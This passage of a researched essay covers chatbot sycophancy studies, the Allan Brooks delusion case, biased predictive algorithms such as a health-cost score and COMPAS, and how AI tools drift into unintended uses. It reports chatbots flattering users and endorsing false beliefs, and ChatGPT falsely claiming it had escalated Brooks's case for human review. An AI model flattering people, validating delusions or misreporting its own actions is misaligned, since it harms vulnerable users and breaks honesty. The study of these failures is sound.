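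It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from flattery, because no group received neutral advice. The researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Disapproval may have caused some of the gap by making people doubt themselves. The disapproving chatbot condemned whatever the user had done, but some of those 800 people had presumably been in the right, so an apology from them would not have been an improvement. Participants gave their ratings straight after the exchange, and nobody followed up to see who made peace. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a short chat can sway people's view of their own conduct, but weaker evidence of lasting harm.

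The experiments support the assumption that raters prefer agreeable replies. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains on ratings like these will reward agreement without meaning to.

### Warmth without ratings

A model can also become more sycophantic without anyone rating its replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 29 April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, and asked each model questions with checkable answers before and after the training.

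| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points, well below the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

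For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These cold models performed between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the originals, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong.

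The researchers suspect that the models picked up a habit from human writing, in which people often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone to be kind. That would fit how text predictors learn which things tend to occur together, but the researchers did not test the explanation. They also used models from 2024 and a simpler method than the large developers use. When they only instructed models to be warm, the effect was smaller and less consistent. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether this would keep models both warm and truthful.

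### When validation does harm

A writing assistant can be fairly agreeable without doing much harm. If it overpraises a cover letter, the applicant can still ask a friend to check the letter. Someone who uses the same model for emotional support may have nothing comparable to check, and for some people the agreement itself is harmful.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Other people's doubts are part of that evidence. A chatbot that agrees with the belief removes one source of doubt and seems to confirm the belief independently. The chatbot also bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long run of agreement makes further agreement more likely.

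Compulsive reassurance-seeking is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder. For example, a person asks whether a passing violent thought makes them dangerous, and someone says no. The answer brings brief relief, which teaches the person to ask again when the doubt returns. Therapists often treat this by gradually withholding reassurance, so that the person learns to tolerate the doubt. A chatbot will keep giving reassurance at any hour, however many times the person asks. Every answer may be true, so a test of factual accuracy would not detect the problem, and the user might well give each one a thumbs-up.

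The best-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a delusion is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing this.

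Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He applied classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Futurism reports that they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. These figures come from one sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, and they can't show how common such conversations are.

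ChatGPT remained agreeable even after Brooks realised what had happened. When he wanted to report the conversation to OpenAI, it told him that it had escalated the case for human review, which it had no means of doing. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team. Adler found that the team sent generic replies, including advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down, though during the delusion Brooks would more likely have rated those answers well.

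Adler dates the episode to May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so that update can't be the whole explanation.

In some of the 17 cases that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed from news reports, people similarly moved from ordinary practical use to a consuming fixation (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). This is scope creep by a single user, with no manager to notice it. But journalists pick striking cases, and someone who is already becoming ill may seek out a chatbot. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* quotes one researcher's view that AI can set off a decline without creating the biological conditions for it. Families have sued developers over several deaths. But Sen, in *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, points out that the *Science* and *Nature* studies don't prove that sycophancy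 caused the death in the case he describes.

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems by giving models the same messages and judging their replies. Psychiatric Times (2025) cites a Stanford study in which chatbots validated delusional beliefs when they should have challenged them. But testing single replies may miss what happens over hundreds of messages, and most tests send text directly to the model rather than through the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each and compared the app with direct access to the model. These conversations were still much shorter than the Brooks transcript.

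### Benefits, improvements and human flatterers

Many people say that talking to a chatbot makes them feel better. A commenter on *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. If even a fraction of those reports are accurate, the benefit is large, and a fair assessment has to include it. However, interviews can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The data also date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the benefit may come more from having someone to talk to at any hour than from sycophancy.

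Developers can also reduce the problem. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases because of a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model. It later claimed success in handling sensitive conversations. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* presents that claim alongside Adler's warning that companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them. When researchers replayed transcripts from people who had reported psychological harm, some delusion-linked behaviours were less common in larger and more recent models, but the rates remained high and did not fall steadily.

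Human advisers flatter too. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often tell white lies to protect a relationship, and that honesty is harder when a friend is struggling. The human replies in the *Science* study came from Reddit users and professional columnists, who have no friendship to protect. The doctor's closest friend might well approve of her email as readily as a model, so the study's comparison probably exaggerates the difference between a chatbot and the person she would otherwise have asked. In the experiments, flattery also had the same effect on people's judgement when they thought a human had written it.

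But the doctor knows that her friend is on her side and can take that into account. The friend may also know the colleague, and will eventually get tired of the subject. By contrast, participants in the *Science* experiments often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the stated source, people who saw their adviser as more objective were also more swayed by its approval.

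## What happens when a prediction is used to decide about people?

Suppose the hospital buys a tool that scores every patient by how much care they are likely to need next year. The hospital then offers weekly phone calls from a nurse to the patients with the highest scores. Unlike the doctor who asked for advice about her email, these patients didn't ask for their scores, and they may never learn that the scores exist.

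Even an accurate score can be the wrong basis for this decision. The model may predict something other than need, the phone calls may do little for the patients with the highest scores, and the developer may have trained the model on people unlike the hospital's patients.

### Predicting spending to find need

Many American health systems run programmes like this for patients with complex needs. Because the nurses and extra appointments are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines one widely used algorithm. Its stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, but it was optimised to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost is a proxy for need, and insurers already record it.

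Two invented patients, Ruth and Dana, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia, all equally severe. Ruth lives near a clinic and sees three specialists, so her care costs $12,000 a year. Dana has two jobs and lives an hour from the clinic, so she misses appointments and her care costs $7,000. A good model of spending will predict both figures correctly. If a programme assigns a nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, Ruth gets one and Dana doesn't. A third patient, who has only two of the four conditions but whose care costs $10,500, also gets a nurse. More data or a better model can't correct Dana's exclusion, because all three predictions are already right.

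Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. All had insurance, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' biases.

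The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A buyer who tested how well the tool predicted spending would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile, the score at which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

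The study's best-known figure is that correcting this gap would raise Black patients' share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this with a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but not what a better algorithm would achieve, because it used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict.

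In a second experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different targets. When the target was cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, the share nearly doubled to 26.7%, though this was still well below 46.5%. The model trained on chronic conditions was also less useful for controlling spending, since the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

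Doctors could have corrected some of the errors, since they made many of the final enrolment decisions. But 19.2% of the enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The developer's target was a common choice. Reducing costs was one of the programme's aims, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The health system used the score for exactly the purpose the developer offered it for, so the error came entirely from the difference between that purpose and the optimisation target.

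### How COMPAS reached sentencing

Northpointe designed COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment, but courts later used it at sentencing. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), only probation and parole departments used such tools at first, to choose supervision and treatment. Courts then adopted them for sentencing as part of a national effort to reduce reoffending. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS across the state in 2012, and its staff attached the scores to the reports they wrote for judges before sentencing.

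One of these reports concerned Eric Loomis. Prosecutors believed that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The sentence was six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

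Loomis argued on appeal that this use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check it. An expert witness for the defence said judges should not use the scores for decisions about imprisonment because COMPAS was not designed for that.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The court also required any report containing a score to give judges four warnings about its accuracy:

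- Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin.
- Some studies had questioned whether it classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

The court recognised that a tool designed for corrections was being brought into sentencing, where different principles apply. Sentencing has several purposes, and only some concern reoffending. Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would not show how much punishment a crime deserves.

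Later accounts of the ruling include both the permission it gave and the limits it set. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, wrote in the headline of *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the tool's use in sentencing, but it also quoted the court's conditions. The State of Wisconsin (2017) told the US Supreme Court that a judge could consider a risk assessment as long as the sentence was not based on it.

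That distinction is hard to apply. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But in a closer case, a score that a judge "considers" might tip the decision towards prison, and nobody could tell from the outside.

COMPAS also has a proxy problem. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records mostly show who was arrested again. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will appear more likely to reoffend even when they behave no differently. So a study can show that COMPAS predicts rearrest well without showing that it predicts crime well.

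The warning about minority offenders partly reflects an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which examined the scores of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk by COMPAS. Northpointe disputed the analysis. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains that part of the dispute comes from arithmetic. If two groups have different rearrest rates, a score that means the same thing for both generally can't produce equal false alarm rates.

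For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. In both groups, police rearrest 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score. In total, they rearrest 40 people in group A and 28 in group B.

| Group | High scores | High scores, not rearrested | All people not rearrested | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 72 | 11% |

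A high score is equally reliable in both groups, yet among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are three times as likely as those in the other group to receive one. A developer can equalise these false alarms only by letting a high score indicate a different likelihood of rearrest in each group. Better data could show how much of the difference in rearrests comes from policing, but it would not settle whether fairness requires equal reliability or equal false alarm rates, which is a moral question.

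### When the decision changes the outcome

Even with a perfect measure of need, the hospital might not know whom to phone. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, explain why by contrasting two decisions. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because an umbrella works in any rain and carrying it doesn't change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it, and most decisions about people are more like the doctor's.

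In the notation that Liu and colleagues use, Y(0) is what happens to a person without the intervention and Y(1) is what happens with it. X stands for what the institution knows about the person, and E for an average over people with the same X. If Y is something bad, such as an emergency admission, the hospital could choose patients by either of these rules:

- by risk: E[Y(0) | X] > t
- by benefit: E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

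The threshold t depends on how many places the hospital has. The two rules can pick different people, as two more invented patients show.

| Patient | Chance of emergency admission without calls | Chance with calls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Lena | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Omar is at greater risk of an emergency admission than Lena, perhaps because he has an advanced illness that phone calls can't do much about. Lena keeps forgetting her tablets, and a call reminds her. Phoning 100 patients like Omar would prevent about 5 emergency admissions, whereas phoning 100 like Lena would prevent about 20. A score that ranks Omar first predicts risk correctly but is a poor guide to who would benefit most from a call.

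Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the calls. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing similar groups. Without one, researchers have to assume that their records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A judge, for example, may have acted on a defendant's manner in court, which no database contains.

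Past decisions can also distort the risk estimate. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma had done well because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. If a hospital had given these patients less care because of their low scores, it would have removed the cause of their good results.

A person's risk is sometimes a rough guide to how much an intervention will help them. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used risk scores to recommend which defendants should be supervised before trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision did somewhat more to prevent missed court dates among higher-risk defendants. But the average effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic ones, so using one risk threshold for everybody did not direct supervision to the defendants for whom it worked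 best. The researchers warn that these estimates are too limited to support a policy.

In an earlier programme for unemployed Americans, officials used a model to score claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need benefits, and required the highest scorers to attend job services and training. The model predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

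An institution may still have good reasons to choose people by risk, such as a belief that the worst-off deserve help first, even if others would gain more from it. Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral reason, but they object when institutions assume without checking that helping those at highest risk is also the most efficient choice.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that problems like these affect the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They call this practice *predictive optimization*. The definition excludes software that applies a written rule for welfare payments and a model that copies how teachers mark essays, because neither predicts what someone will do.

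The team read 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 applications that might fit the definition. It examined eight of them closely, including COMPAS, the health-cost algorithm, and systems for hiring, lending and investigating families for child maltreatment. It then assessed each one against seven criticisms:

| Criticism | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting a higher bail because of a risk score can itself make reoffending more likely |
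| The target differs from what people care about | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The people scored differ from those in the training data | A pretrial tool was used in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
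| People can't easily contest the result | An automated system in the Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for kidney transplants would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

The team concluded that all seven criticisms apply to all eight systems, but in 34 of the 56 combinations of criticism and system, the paper marks the evidence as partial or circumstantial, often because the developer had published so little. The team also chose the most consequential systems rather than a random sample. According to its newsletter post, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, it picked the seven criticisms from over 100 papers because they challenged developers' claims. The study is therefore strong evidence that these faults recur in important systems, but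 weaker evidence that nearly every system of this kind has them.

The paper's main claim also changed between versions. The abstract of the February 2023 draft calls predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the journal version, which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues published under the same title in 2024, says instead that predictive optimization's problems cause it to "fail on its own terms".

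Calling a practice presumptively illegitimate means that a court or employer has no right to decide about people in this way until it has justified doing so. A practice fails on its own terms if it doesn't deliver what its sellers promise, which for these systems is accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Someone could accept that a hiring tool works badly without thinking that an employer has no right to use it, or could object to an accurate tool, for instance because they believe judges should punish people only for what they have already done.

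The draft makes both claims and uses one to support the other. Wang and colleagues argue that the public has put up with these systems because of what developers promised, so keeping those promises is a minimum condition of legitimacy. If the systems usually fall short of those promises, their users should have to justify each new system. The journal abstract states the claim about performance, which researchers can test more directly, but still places the burden of evidence on developers. Neither version depends on the design-purpose argument, since a system can fail in all seven ways while doing exactly the job its developer built it for.

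### Compared with what?

People also make biased and inconsistent decisions, and no judge can state the exact formula behind a sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that written rules are often crude and that officials rarely test whether they work. So a prediction tool that makes many mistakes may still be better than what it replaces. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which risk assessments made some judges more lenient. When New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017, it required judges to consider a risk score but left the decision to them.

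This is a good reason to compare a tool with the actual alternative, but it doesn't show that the tool will do better. One study that Wang and colleagues cite found that COMPAS predicted no more accurately than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A tool can also repeat one mistake in hundreds of institutions, whereas different judges make different mistakes. But researchers can test a tool on thousands of cases at once. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health-cost error to its source because they had the algorithm's target, inputs and scores. Nobody has a comparable record of why doctors favour some patients.

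Simple rules are another alternative. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials gave priority to categories such as older people and health workers instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. The rules relied on rough prediction, since age strongly affects risk, but people could understand and argue about them. Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries among qualified applicants when nobody can predict reliably who will do best, though not for decisions such as bail.

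Developers can often fix a bad target, as the retrained health algorithm shows. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for finding bad targets, which identified the problem with health costs using the records of only 1,024 patients. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. If Dana rarely sees a doctor, some of her illnesses may be missing from her records. For crime, there may be no better target, because nobody records the offences that the police never discover. Even with a better measure of need, the hospital would not know whether its phone calls help.

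For that, the hospital has to test the whole programme, and such tests have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used data on students' progress to decide whom to help. Graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points, but the trial can't show how much of the rise came from the predictions and how much from the advice. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out of school found weak or no effects. Information about schools and districts was also as useful as individual scores for directing help, presumably because pupils at risk were concentrated in the same places.

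Hospitals have had similarly varied results with tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested one widely used tool, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Deaths fell after a hospital introduced a different system, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. These results suggest that prediction can help, but a buyer can't infer one tool's benefits from another's success.

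Money may be better spent on expanding a service than on improving predictions about who needs it. In a study of German unemployment services that Liu and colleagues discuss, adding places usually did more good than choosing people more accurately when places were very scarce. Similarly, a hospital with enough nurses for only 3% of its patients might do better to hire another nurse than to buy another predictive score.

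### Scores in current use

American public agencies still rely heavily on such predictions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population lived in places that used risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. The US Department of Justice listed 315 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory and classed 114 as "high-impact", according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Most of these uses, which range from legal research to face recognition, don't involve scoring individuals, but several do.

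In US federal prisons, one system, BRAVO, predicts which new inmates are likely to misbehave, and the Bureau of Prisons uses its predictions to assign their security levels. Another, PATTERN, predicts reoffending. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that PATTERN could in effect determine who gets access to certain programmes and services.

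Both uses are closer to what Northpointe designed COMPAS for than sentencing was, since they help prison staff place and manage inmates. But stricter conditions might make an inmate behave better or worse, and the inmates most likely to reoffend aren't necessarily the ones a course would help most. To measure these effects, the Bureau of Prisons would need to compare how similar inmates fare under different conditions.

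## How do AI tools come to be used for more than they were built for?

COMPAS reached the courtroom because corrections staff attached its scores to reports that judges already read. With other AI tools, a user may use a chatbot for a new task, an organisation may give a general tool specialist work, a seller may add functions to software its customers already have, or a developer may build a new product on someone else's model. A different person decides on the new use in each case, and who decides affects whether anyone tests the tool for that use first.

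### Users take a chatbot to new tasks

The doctor asked the hospital's language model about her email without needing permission, though nobody had approved that use. The companies that run chatbots have the best records of how often this happens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published studies in which a language model sorted conversations by topic, mostly without anyone reading them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a later figure for questions about health care. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a million conversations from March and April 2026, cut them to about 639,000 to count each user only once, and looked for people asking what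 they should do in their own lives. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026.

| Source | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages | Over 5% about health care |
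| Anthropic | Claude conversations | About 6% asked for personal guidance, and 27% of those concerned health and wellness |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Copilot conversations about health | Nearly one in five about personal symptoms or conditions, and about 4% about emotional wellbeing |

These figures don't show which chatbot people consult most about their health. Anthropic's percentages imply that about 1.6% of Claude conversations sought personal guidance on health, but the company excluded requests for facts, so a question about a drug's side effects would not count. The Copilot study includes only health conversations, so it can't show how common they are. Microsoft's earlier study, *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), covered 37.5 million conversations on all topics, and GeekWire (2025) reports that health dominated use on phones.

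A small percentage of use can also involve many people. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2025, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection comes to roughly 50 million a day. OpenAI estimates that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about health care each week. LiveMint's *People are using ChatGPT like a therapist, and it's getting concerning* cites a survey in which nearly half of Europeans aged 11 to 25 had discussed personal or emotional matters with a chatbot. This is consistent with the 1.9% figure because the survey counts someone who did it once the same as someone who does it every night.

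It is harder to establish whether people have drifted towards such uses. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mainly because existing users changed their habits. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), later OpenAI data showed work-related messaging declining steadily through December 2025. But messages "unrelated to work" include holiday plans and recipes, which are within a chatbot's purpose. The number of work messages also more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, so users as a whole added personal tasks without giving up work ones.

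OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift by following people from the month they signed up. Of 53 kinds of task, they had tried twice as many after six months as in their first 28 days. But this count is cumulative, so it cannot fall. A user who writes emails every week, plans one holiday and fills in one tax form may go from one kind of task to three in six months, even if she always meant to use the chatbot for all three.

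Companies offer chatbots as general assistants and revise the offer as people's habits change, so it can be hard to say when someone is using one beyond its purpose. LiveMint quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, as saying that advice and emotional support were "not the original intent of these tools". When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a service that can connect to a user's medical records, it said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI says the service can help users understand test results but is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

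That exclusion is more useful than the broad purpose for judging when someone has gone beyond what the seller offers, but a user can move into excluded use with a single message. Someone who asks what a high potassium result means is using the service as OpenAI describes it. If he then asks whether the potassium explains his palpitations, he is arguably asking for a diagnosis.

He makes that decision alone, quite possibly late in the evening. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional health increase in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or a parent. Anthropic says it did not design Claude for medical guidance, but it found users who said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, and who may otherwise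 have no advice at all.

Nobody assesses such a use before it happens. The developer may have tested the model on medical questions in general, but not with this person's history or the details he leaves out. Anthropic found questions about medication doses and infant care in its sample and now plans tests for these high-stakes areas, so at least some testing will come after people have begun to rely on the answers.

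### Staff bring chatbots to work

People also use personal chatbots at work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on its consumer plans. Individuals generally manage these accounts themselves, so an employer may not know that its staff are using them to write records.

Researchers call unsanctioned use of this kind *shadow AI*. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy or water. Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, which it credited to blocking unapproved tools early. Elsewhere, interviewees described the practice as routine, even after their employer had supplied an approved alternative. One manager guessed that 80% or 90% of people did it, but the study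 did not check this against computer logs. Interviewees reported no safety-critical uses or major incidents.

Unsanctioned use differs from off-purpose use. An engineer who has a public chatbot polish a report is using it for a purpose its seller intended, but she may be breaking her employer's rules and giving the chatbot confidential data, and her employer misses the chance to review security and privacy. Her colleague might ask the company's approved chatbot to check a pressure calculation. This breaks no rule, but the company reviewed the chatbot without reviewing that task, and perhaps nobody has tested the chatbot on it.

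Arnett, the chief editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, largely because people use them without checking the output enough. In one test, ECRI asked chatbots about the electrode that carries current away from a patient's body during electrosurgery. Several said that staff could place it over the shoulder blade, a placement that can increase the risk of burns. Other answers could have led staff to choose the wrong ultrasound gel or protective gowns.

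These look like ordinary reference questions to a busy nurse, which is probably why someone would ask a chatbot. ECRI's examples show that the answers can be dangerous, but the examples come from tests, so they don't show how often patients are harmed.

### Organisations give general tools specialist work

An employer may also officially decide to use an AI tool for more than it was built for. The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates complaints about discrimination and privacy in health care. According to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, the office has been piloting ChatGPT in its investigations, citing staff shortages. The department had moved to dismiss thousands of employees over the previous year.

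The office's entry in the department's public list of AI uses mentions two tasks: explaining complex legal concepts in plain language, and finding patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An investigator who knows the law can check an explanation against the statute. Checking a pattern is much harder, because ChatGPT's answer doesn't show which rulings it overlooked. To find them, she would have to search the rulings herself, and the office no longer has enough people to do that.

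The entry includes no explanation of how the pilot relieves the shortage. Only one entry in the HHS list gives a place where the public can find a privacy impact assessment, which agencies must produce for technology that collects personal information. The office may have carried out checks that it did not publish, but an outsider can't tell what it tested or whether it treated the two tasks differently.

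An AI tool's use can widen even when its written purpose stays narrow, as the FBI's face recognition shows. According to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, police submit a photograph to a system called Next Generation Identification, which returns a ranked list of candidates. Under FBI policy, these results are investigative leads and not probable cause, the grounds American police need for an arrest.

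That rule limits what investigators may conclude from the list, but the list can still influence other evidence. Suppose a detective shows the top candidate's photograph to a witness with a vague memory of the suspect, and the witness says it is the right man. The detective now seems to have two pieces of evidence, a match and an identification, but the witness saw that face because the software ranked it first. If the top candidate is a stranger who resembles the suspect, the resemblance may mislead the witness too. Police have wrongly arrested people after mistaken face matches, although the article doesn't attribute any of those arrests to the FBI.

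The FBI reported five new projects that generate leads from suggested face matches and other data, four of them already in operation. Federal policy required agencies to document safeguards for their most consequential AI uses by early April 2026. As the deadline approached, an outside analysis found that the FBI had not completed the required steps for any such system in operation. This is good evidence that public documentation was incomplete for a tool that is easy to rely on too much. Showing that agents went beyond the policy would require examining how they used the lists of suggested matches in actual cases.

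### Sellers add functions

Hospitals buy electronic record systems to store and retrieve patients' notes. Epic, which makes such a system, also supplies a tool that reads a patient's message and information from their chart, then drafts a reply for the doctor to edit. This can seem like a small addition to a product the hospital already knows, even though the system is now drafting medical advice as well as storing records.

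Stanford Medicine Children's Health tested the tool in an 11-month study with 61 clinicians. Arnett reports that children's doctors and nurses used the drafts in about 13% of messages, compared with 18% in obstetrics. The children's staff felt they saved about 1.2 minutes per message and reported a lower task load after eight weeks, but burnout did not change. These results concern the clinicians' experience. A hospital would also want to know how often the drafts were medically wrong and how often the person editing them noticed the errors.

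Clinical scribes take a similar path. A scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Sonia Gupta, a radiologist and chief medical officer of Optum Enterprise Imaging, told Arnett that language models now do this, and also draft radiology reports and bring up references for a particular diagnosis. Each function reuses the same text, but the standard for a correct answer changes:

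- A transcript should contain everything that was said, so any missing sentence is an error.
- A summary has to leave most sentences out, so a missing sentence is an error only if it mattered to the patient's care.
- A billing code depends on what the doctor did and on the insurer's rules, and the recording may contain neither.

A seller that had tested its scribe by counting wrong words would have evidence only about the transcript. Felix Busch of the Technical University of Munich told Arnett that he worries more about omissions than invented facts. A summary that leaves out a lung nodule still reads well. In a study he worked on, a language model simplified CT reports for cancer patients, whose median reading time fell from seven minutes to two. Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of cases and clinically relevant omissions in 7%. A scribe's error rates could be quite different, but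 anyone who reads only its summary would have the same difficulty spotting what is missing.

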